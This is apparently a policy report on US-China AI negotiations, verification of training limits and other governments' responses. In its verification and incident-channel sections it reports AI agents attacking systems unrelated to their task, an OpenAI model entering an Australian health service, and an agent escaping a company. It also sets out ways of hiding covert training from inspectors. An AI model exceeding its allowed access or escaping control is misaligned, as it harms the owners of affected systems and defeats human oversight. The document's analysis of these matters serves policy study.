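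Other writers want negotiated limits on the most advanced systems. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, suggests agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". More ambitious proposals would forbid training above a fixed amount of computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give a figure for the limit. The strictest would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Another sets the limit at 10²⁵, and the remaining two set it at 10²⁷ but would require a licence from 10²⁵.

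James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings event that arms control was not yet a suitable framework. He pointed out that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need.

| Proposal | Chips in return for safety promises | China's openly released models |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical exchange | No; keep chips out of the AI talks | Study how to make them safer, without pressing China to stop releasing them |
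| Wider agenda | Discuss chips, and drop the American conditions on buying them | Do not treat them as a security threat |
| Minimal engagement | No | Harding does not discuss them, but would distrust any promise that nobody could check |
| Negotiated limits | McGuire says no; some drafts would allow new chips only in monitored data centres | The limit would apply to them too, but could not recall a published model |

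### Chips for safety promises

Suppose the United States licensed 100,000 H200 chips for China, and China promised in return to test every frontier model for dangerous abilities before release. Both governments could count the chips, but nobody outside China could easily tell whether the tests took place or whether a bad result ever delayed a release. China could also stop testing a year later and still use the chips.

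This is the best argument against the trade. The United States could send the chips in batches and stop if China broke its word, but American officials would still need a way to detect violations. Rewarding safety tests with chips might also give Chinese officials a motive to hold back tests they would otherwise have ordered.

The case for discussing chips is that Beijing sees talks without them as one-sided, as it did in Geneva. The Fudan authors expect gradual consultations on particular technical issues, since a sweeping relaxation of the controls is unlikely. But they also explain why offering chips might gain the United States little. The American share of the revenue could look like a charge on China's computing infrastructure, they write, and sending the chips through the United States for testing raises fears of tampering. They think China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval"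 in place of fair market access. The Chinese government's reluctance to let in H200s that the United States had already approved supports their view.

The trade therefore looks bad to both governments. The United States would give up goods it could not take back, and China would depend on a supplier that stopped H20 sales without warning in April 2025.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants American companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities and Washington to coordinate with China on safety, as far as it can verify compliance. He also wants the United States not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making machines. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry publicly criticised the essay. Beijing could easily read the plan as a request that China slow down while it is behind the United States.

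MacCarthy and Schonander propose moving export controls to separate talks. This is probably the most workable arrangement, but it will be hard to maintain while Bessent leads both sets of talks.

### Openly released models

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which conflicts with Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists, because anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards. The conflict is growing as the models improve. China Daily reported that in October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models about 3 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from about 15 per cent earlier in the year. Benchmark scores are only a rough guide to dangerous abilities.

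China has commercial and diplomatic reasons to keep publishing. The Fudan authors note that developers around the world build products on cheap or free Chinese models, and that Chinese cloud services and programming tools may spread with them. Cai warns against using AI security as a general excuse to restrict open models, scientific exchange and the movement of researchers.

MacCarthy and Schonander advise the United States not to press China to restrict its open models. They argue that such a demand would look odd because the United States doesn't restrict its own open models, and the Trump administration praised their "geostrategic value" in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. They would rather have experts from both countries work on making open models more secure, which is still an unsolved technical problem.

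Their advice would keep the talks going but would not solve Bessent's problem. Until there is a technical solution, the most reliable safeguard is to test a model before publishing its weights and to withhold them if the model is too dangerous. Each government could ask this of its own developers and set its own threshold. Since this would mainly burden Chinese companies, Chinese officials would probably want something in return, most obviously chips.

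Open models also complicate a limit on training, since a user can start from a published model and train it a little further. One of the drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compared deals with this by forbidding more than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model, a tenth of its limit for new models.

### What an outsider could see of the promises so far

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) defines verification as checking whether a claim is true, for example whether a party has done what it says. The commitments the US and Chinese governments have made so far include no arrangements for this.

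| Commitment | What an outsider could see | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Laws, published policy, officers' statements | The software in command centres and how much leaders rely on it |
| Humans take part in military decisions | New rules, and how weapons behave in exercises or combat | Who approved an attack and what that person knew |
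| Governments report serious AI incidents | Whether a warning came before an incident became public | Incidents that only the responsible country knows about |
| Experts exchange testing methods | Meetings, published methods, results on models anyone can download | Methods that either side holds back |

The promise to keep nuclear launch decisions under human control is almost impossible to verify. An inspector inside a command centre could watch officers at work but would also learn how to attack the system, so neither government is likely to allow it. Even a launch would not show whether the promise had been kept, because a missile flies the same way whether a person or a program ordered it.

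Observing weapons in use reveals slightly more. If a Chinese drone attacked a ship after jamming had cut its radio link, the ship's crew could infer that the drone had completed the attack on its own. But they could not tell whether an officer had approved that type of target before launch, and such approval might satisfy the understanding as Bessent described it.

A promise to report incidents can be partly checked, because the victim may discover an incident without being told. Amodei describes a 2026 incident, involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation. If a similar swarm broke into a company in Shanghai, Chinese officials could compare the date of the break-in with the date of any American warning. The public could make that comparison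 only if one of the governments released the messages.

The exchange of testing methods is the least formal of these commitments, resting only on what Bessent said he expected, but it is the easiest to check. Experts in both countries could download the same open model, run their own tests and compare results. If the American tests found a hacking ability that the Chinese tests missed, the Chinese team would either have a weaker method or be withholding a better one. The comparison would not work with the leading American models unless their developers gave Chinese testers access.

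### Ways to check a limit on training

A limit on training would be easier to verify than a limit on how people use a model, because large training runs need a lot of chips, buildings and electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into watching the data centres that governments declare, tracking new chips, and finding data centres that governments hide.

Inspectors could in principle follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre because so few companies are involved in making them. The supply chain depends on TSMC, three makers of fast memory, and the Dutch company ASML, which alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Such tracking would not cover the chips China designs and makes for itself unless China opened its own factories to inspection. Fudan researchers put those chips at more than 41 per cent of shipments in the Chinese market in 2025.

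The chips already in use are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes that international inspectors count the chips in the data centres a government declares and install cameras to make sure none leave. Inspectors could also check what the chips are doing by asking the operator to save copies of a model during training. They would then repeat a short stretch of the training themselves and see whether the results match. Each country would have to let foreigners handle some of its companies' most valuable secrets, or agree on a method that hides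 them.

Satellites can find large data centres without anybody's permission. A site with 10,000 chips of the Nvidia H100 class draws about 10 megawatts and needs big cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. They warn that this is one study, that intelligence agencies may do better, and that a government trying hard to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might succeed.

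Electricity meters could show what a known data centre is doing. In training, thousands of chips typically calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted in April that no published study had measured this method's false alarm rate. Six months later, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reported simulations in which a detection program caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs at sites that claimed only to be running finished models for users, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

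Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, but only enormous variation in the amount of work per step succeeded. In its strongest form, this method hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small trials, training an equally good model this way also took 93 to 267 per cent more computation. The results are encouraging, but real data centres may be noisier than simulated ones, and other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, may look more like training than chatbot traffic does.

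Inspectors can also use a power meter to calculate an upper limit on how much computing a site has done, because every calculation uses energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) develops this idea for cases where inspectors cannot trust readings from the chips.

Chips that report their own location or workload would give inspectors much more detail, but the operator controls the chips and may be able to falsify the reports. The idea also has a political problem in China, where the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia in 2025 over alleged backdoors. An American chip that reported to foreign inspectors would be close to what the agency suspected.

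None of these methods determines who would do the checking. Koopmanschap and Barten do not resolve how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

### A worked example: 10²⁶ operations

Suppose the two countries agreed to forbid training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a company wanted to break the rule with H100-class chips. Each chip can in theory perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it sits idle much of the time until data arrives, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is a reasonable assumption.

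- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of work for one chip
- 2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day = about 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million ÷ 30,000 chips = about 96 days

At roughly a kilowatt per chip, the site would draw 30 megawatts for more than three months, three times the power level at which satellite detection becomes reliable. If an inspector had a meter at the site and the company disguised the rhythm of its power use, the extra computation this requires would lengthen the run to between 186 and 354 days, assuming the results from small trials hold at this scale.

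The company could instead split the work among four sites of 7,500 chips each. Each site would draw about 7.5 megawatts, and satellites might miss them all. The sites would have to exchange data over long distances, which would slow training, but Scher and Thiergart expect cheating to take this form if governments ban large runs.

A lower limit is much harder to enforce. The last column assumes a single site of 9,000 chips, just small enough that satellites might fail to detect it.

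| Limit, in operations | Chip-days needed | Days on 30,000 chips | Days on 9,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 2.9 million | 96 | 322 |
| 10²⁵ | 290,000 | 10 | 32 |
| 10²⁴ | 29,000 | 1 | 3 |

### Strong models that need less computation

The higher limit, 10²⁶ operations, looks less useful in light of figures Anthropic published on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had needed fewer operations than that, and in many cases "considerably less". A treaty with that limit would not have covered these models, some of which advanced the frontier.

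According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a rule based only on 10²⁶ operations could miss capable models, and that such a threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers in domestic law. By the calculation above, a company with 9,000 chips could reach that in about a month. Lowering the limit enough to cover today's strong models would therefore bring it to a level that satellites can't reliably check.

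The disclosure does not show that every frontier model takes this little compute to train. In the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), one commenter pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The commenter guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5, and thought that better methods might since have cut the compute needed for an equally good model to a third, or 10²⁶. If so, a limit of 10²⁶ would still have covered Fable 5 when Anthropic trained it, but would barely cover an equivalent model today. Other developers keep their figures secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic is typical.

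Better training methods come from research, which needs far fewer chips than a full training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how a government might develop a forbidden technique on a small secret cluster and then use it in a large data centre that inspectors monitor. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar techniques there, but only if the operator let them examine its training methods in detail.

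Another option is to limit what models can do instead of how much computation went into them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies use pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each company would promise not to pass an agreed level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but noted that the measure does not cover the second stage, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. The measure would also be hard to use in an agreement between governments, because satellites and electricity meters cannot measure loss.

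Checking promises to slow down would require someone inside the companies. Amodei calls embedded evaluators, outside experts with the access of an employee, the key step for verifying such promises, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could check abilities and training methods as well as the amount of computation. For an agreement with China, both governments would have to let evaluators they both trusted into their leading laboratories, which is far more than either has offered.

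## How other governments have responded

No other government took part in the trade truce, the AI dialogue or the incident channel, but the results affect many of them. American licences can determine whether a Dutch company sells a machine or a Malaysian data centre opens. Few other governments are known to have commented officially on the AI talks, so their views are easier to see in how they have enforced American controls and which international texts they have signed.

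### Countries that supply chip technology

In 2019, under pressure from American officials, the Dutch government did not renew an export licence that the Dutch company ASML needed to sell its most advanced chip-making machines to China. Asia Times (2026) writes that the United States barred the sales, but legally the decision was the Dutch government's. ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources from San Diego, so Washington could threaten to control their export itself.

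After the American chip rule of October 2022, officials from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding on chip-making equipment, but published no text. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023. In September, the Netherlands began requiring them for some of ASML's deep-ultraviolet machines, an older type that can still print fairly advanced chips. Neither rule named China, and Japan's trade minister said his country's rule was not aimed at any particular country. The Chinese government evidently did not believe this, since it announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium exports three days after the Dutch government published its rule.

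In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security claimed authority over some older ASML machines bound for advanced Chinese factories, no matter how few American parts they contained. A year later the Dutch government regained control of licensing for those machines by adopting a restriction close to the American one, so ASML now applies to The Hague for permission.

In August 2024, Dutch Prime Minister Dick Schoof said his government would consider ASML's economic interests before further tightening its export rules for chipmaking equipment. Days later, ASML's chief executive said the American campaign to restrict sales to China was becoming more "economically motivated". ASML had sales to protect, but his suspicion became harder to dismiss in 2025, when Washington lifted its limits on selling chip design software to China in return for rare-earth magnets.

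This bargaining affected the Netherlands more directly through Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker caught by the affiliates rule. Court documents showed that in June 2025 American officials had told Dutch diplomats that the company would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption. The Dutch government denied that American pressure was behind its takeover of the company that September. The Dutch minister suspended the takeover order soon after the United States suspended the affiliates rule. The White House, rather than the Dutch government, had announced the resumption of exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory.

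South Korea's main concern is the factories in China where Samsung and SK Hynix make many of their memory chips with American tools. In October 2023, BIS gave both companies open-ended permission to supply those factories. It announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw that permission, and then approved a year's supplies for 2026. South Korea's trade ministry said it had stressed to the Commerce Department how much the world's chip supply depends on these factories. The companies now have to ask for approval each year, whatever the state of relations between Washington and Beijing.

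In October 2025, during a dispute with the United States, China also sanctioned five American subsidiaries of the Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean. It suspended the sanctions within a month under the truce.

Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, has its security at stake as well as sales. In June 2025 its government put Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on its own control list, so Taiwanese companies need approval to supply them. Before Trump met Xi in Busan that October, Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung said he was not worried that Trump would abandon Taiwan. His statement is weak evidence of what Taiwanese officials think, since they would gain nothing by voicing such a fear in public.

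The truce has not protected American allies in their own disputes with China. In January 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military after Japan's prime minister suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could draw in Japanese forces.

### The five countries in the November 2026 rule

Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now fall under the American licence requirement for advanced chips. The Southeast Asian governments mostly responded by promising to cooperate against smuggling and asking what the rule meant. They have reason to be careful, because BIS has threatened to penalise countries that tolerate evasion. Stan says the penalties include Entity List designations.

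Singapore, where Megaspeed is based, replied the same day. A government spokesperson called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Officials were also asking affected companies how the rule would hurt them.

Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the country was "prepared" and did not want to become a place where American goods are passed on to China. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and consulting its data centre industry. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary in an inquiry requested by the FBI. Ang reports that they found unused server racks without their processors, which suggests that nobody installed the chips there.

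No comparable statement from Brazil is known.

Malaysia has said the most, and its position has several parts:

- On 13 November, three days before the rule came out, the trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had left again, and whether they had left legally.
- On 18 November Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani asked Washington to clarify the licensing terms and the rules on serving third parties from data centres, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026).
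- Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said in an interview that the rule would not change relations with China, and that he generally found Beijing easier to deal with, according to The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026).
- On 1 December Anwar told parliament what Malaysia would accept and what it would refuse.

Anwar told parliament that Malaysia accepted an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States. He said it would not accept similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere that invest in Malaysia and make chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Anwar had told Trump the same thing in Manila, on the sidelines of a regional summit.

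This does not quite match the American rule from November. BIS regulates advanced chips going into Malaysia and the Chinese customers who rent them, but the rule does not stop a Chinese company from building a chip factory there. Anwar said the condition was "subject to the existing agreements", so he may have been describing other trade commitments. If so, he refused something the rule doesn't require and kept the option of complying with it.

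Complying may be difficult anyway. Johari asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips because Malaysian officials lacked proper records of the customers, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). Malaysia has required advance notice of exports of American AI chips since July 2025, but these notices do not show who is using the chips that stay in the country.

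By 6 December Anwar sounded more anxious. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reports that he called the situation "quite worrying" though under control, and that tens of thousands of workers could be affected. Anwar had begun working on a response with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong. He also planned to propose a common position for ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, to Indonesia's president, Prabowo Subianto, according to Muhammad's *Anwar to discuss US chips restrictions with Indonesian president* (2026).

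A common position would strengthen these governments because data centre companies could not easily play one country off against another. But ASEAN decides by consensus, most of its members are not on the American list, and Thailand's first response was much more accommodating than Malaysia's.

### The European Union, Britain and India

Britain was an early supporter of bringing the United States and China together on AI safety. It invited China to its AI Safety Summit in November 2023 despite objections from some British politicians. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed the summit's declaration, which recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

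European governments have worried more about decisions made without them. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave 18 partners easy access to American chips, including only ten of the EU's 27 members. Two European commissioners objected publicly, saying EU countries should be able to buy the chips without limits. According to Morrison Foerster, US allies and partners were among those who protested before the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

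The EU also had no part in the US-China talks on rare earths in Kuala Lumpur or Busan, although China's controls of October 2025 applied to European manufacturers as well as American ones. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had to ask Chinese officials afterwards whether the suspension of the controls covered Europe, and they confirmed that it did. European companies benefited from the deal, but they will lose that benefit, without having had a say, if Washington and Beijing let it lapse in January.

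The EU is less exposed to US-China decisions on AI rules because it has its own. Its AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe and presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. If the United States and China settled on a different definition of a dangerous model, developers would have to follow both.

Before the Busan meeting, Trump wrote that "the G2" (group of two) would be convening. Commentators in India and elsewhere took this as a sign that the two powers might settle other countries' affairs between them. If the Indian government shares this concern, it has expressed it mainly by joining international initiatives. In February 2026 it hosted an AI summit in New Delhi and, that same week, joined the American-led Pax Silica group. At the summit, 88 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed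 a general declaration on spreading the benefits of AI.

The United States and China could both sign the text in New Delhi because it required little of them. A year earlier in Paris, about 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. The British government said the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not sufficiently address national security.

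### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate supplies of minerals, chips, energy and computing among countries it trusts. Seven countries signed the founding declaration: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India had also signed by the end of February 2026. The non-binding declaration does not name China, but its aim of reducing "coercive dependencies" is plainly about Chinese control of minerals.

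China's group has a firmer legal basis. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based there. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (Xinhua, 2026) also names Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. The United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing.

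By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) records the vote in China's legislature on 6 November. China used a treaty for this organisation, which it will host, but has used press announcements for its AI arrangements with the United States, none of which has gone through legislative approval.

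The agreement sets broad aims, committing members to promoting cooperation and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". China says the organisation will focus on practical partnerships and on building skills in developing countries. These governments have good reason to want such help, and joining has so far required little of them. But WAICO was still preparing to begin full operations in November, so its value to them is untested.

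In a speech that Xinhua reported in Chinese, Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai and sits on the UN's scientific panel on AI, said developing countries often cannot assess models, audit their safety or help write technical standards. Song also argued that open-source AI lets these countries adapt the technology to local needs. This gives them a direct interest in the US-China talks. If Bessent persuaded China to restrict downloads of powerful models to keep them away from criminals, a university in Laos or Kenya might also lose free access to them.

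Asia Times reports that some Chinese commentators thought Trump wanted AI talks because China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, apparently the WAICO signatories other than China. The dates do not support this, since Trump and Xi had agreed to the talks in May, two months before the signing. The columnist Chen Xia suspected that Washington would use the talks to write global rules that keep other nations permanently behind. China would make the same argument to governments choosing between the two groups.

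Many governments do not want to choose between the United States and China. Indonesia and Brazil joined WAICO in July and were on the American licence list by November. Singapore had helped to found the American-led Pax Silica, but BIS put it on the same list. Membership of Pax Silica did not exempt a country from American controls, which weakens one of the best reasons to join.

### The United Nations

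In 2024 the United States and China supported each other's AI resolutions in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly passed the American resolution, the first of the two, by consensus on 21 March, China News Service reported. It called on governments and others to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, according to eTrade for all's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.

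China's resolution followed in July and dealt with the gap between rich and poor countries. The United States supported it, and the Assembly again passed it without a vote. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, also spoke against planned American limits on investment in Chinese AI. Neither resolution covers military uses. Such General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so each government could support the other's without taking on any obligation.

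The General Assembly created two permanent bodies in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. One is a panel of 40 scientists who assess the evidence on AI, and the other is a yearly dialogue in which governments discuss how to govern it. The Assembly created both without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States opposed the appointment of the panel's members. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. China and many American allies voted in favour.

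Governments held the first dialogue in Geneva over two days in July 2026. The scientists presented a report they had written in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said AI was "too consequential to be shaped by a few". The second dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

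Support for the UN's role looked much weaker in November 2026. A General Assembly committee approved a resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

Russia had proposed the text, which backs the panel and the dialogue, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told state media that the text's supporters wanted to build their digital future without dictates from certain countries and corporations, according to Vesti's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (2026). Some governments may have opposed Russia more than the UN bodies, since many of them had accepted the same panel in February. The result is a poor measure of how many countries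 would prefer to leave AI to Washington and Beijing.

Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) gives one assessment of these meetings in its title. The American position has changed. At the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. China has kept calling for the UN to lead while building its own organisation.

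### Declarations on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed text, but China declined. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not.

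In 2023, the United States opened its own declaration on military AI to other governments. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

The drop from about 60 signatures to 35 matters more than the exact wording, which was not binding. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in A Coruña that Russia and China were moving very fast, and that this made it more urgent both to develop AI and to use it responsibly. A smaller country may hesitate to accept limits that the strongest militaries have refused. Nine months later, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi privately agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, a principle the A Coruña signatories had already publicly supported.

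| Text or body | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-led UN resolution, March 2024 | Consensus | Sponsor | Co-sponsor |
| Chinese-led UN resolution, July 2024 | Consensus | Supported | Sponsor |
| Seoul text on military AI, September 2024 | 61 countries | Endorsed | Declined |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Declined | Endorsed |
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | 7 founding signatories | Founder | Not a member |
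| A Coruña text on military AI, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries | Declined | Declined |
| Appointment of the UN scientific panel, February 2026 | 117 to 2 | Against | For |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| WAICO, July 2026 | 29 signatories, later 38 founding members | Not a member | Founder and host |

### Have the US-China commitments spread?

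No other nuclear-armed state is known to have adopted the wording Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima about human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France had already made a wider commitment with the United States in 2022, so four of the nine nuclear-armed states accept the principle in some form. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not known to have made such a pledge.

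The United States and China have not done much to spread the Lima pledge on human control of nuclear weapons. In November 2025 a UN committee approved a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. American officials had negotiated the wording of the Lima pledge themselves, and accepting it did not oblige them to support a text that other countries wrote and could cite against them. Still, a Russian official who wanted a reason to refuse the pledge could point to the American vote.

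No government is known to have asked to join the incident channel, and neither announcement provides for a third country. The two sides have not settled how the channel works, so there is little for others to join yet. Other countries still have a stake in it. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into an Australian health statistics service, and an agent that escaped from a Chinese company could just as easily spread through rented servers in Malaysia.

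As a US ally, Australia could expect a warning from Washington. Both countries also belong to an international network of government AI testing institutes, which China has not joined. Malaysia is neither a US ally nor a member of the network. Washington and Beijing could make a separate promise to pass on any warning that concerns another country's computers, which would help governments like Malaysia's without including other countries in the talks.
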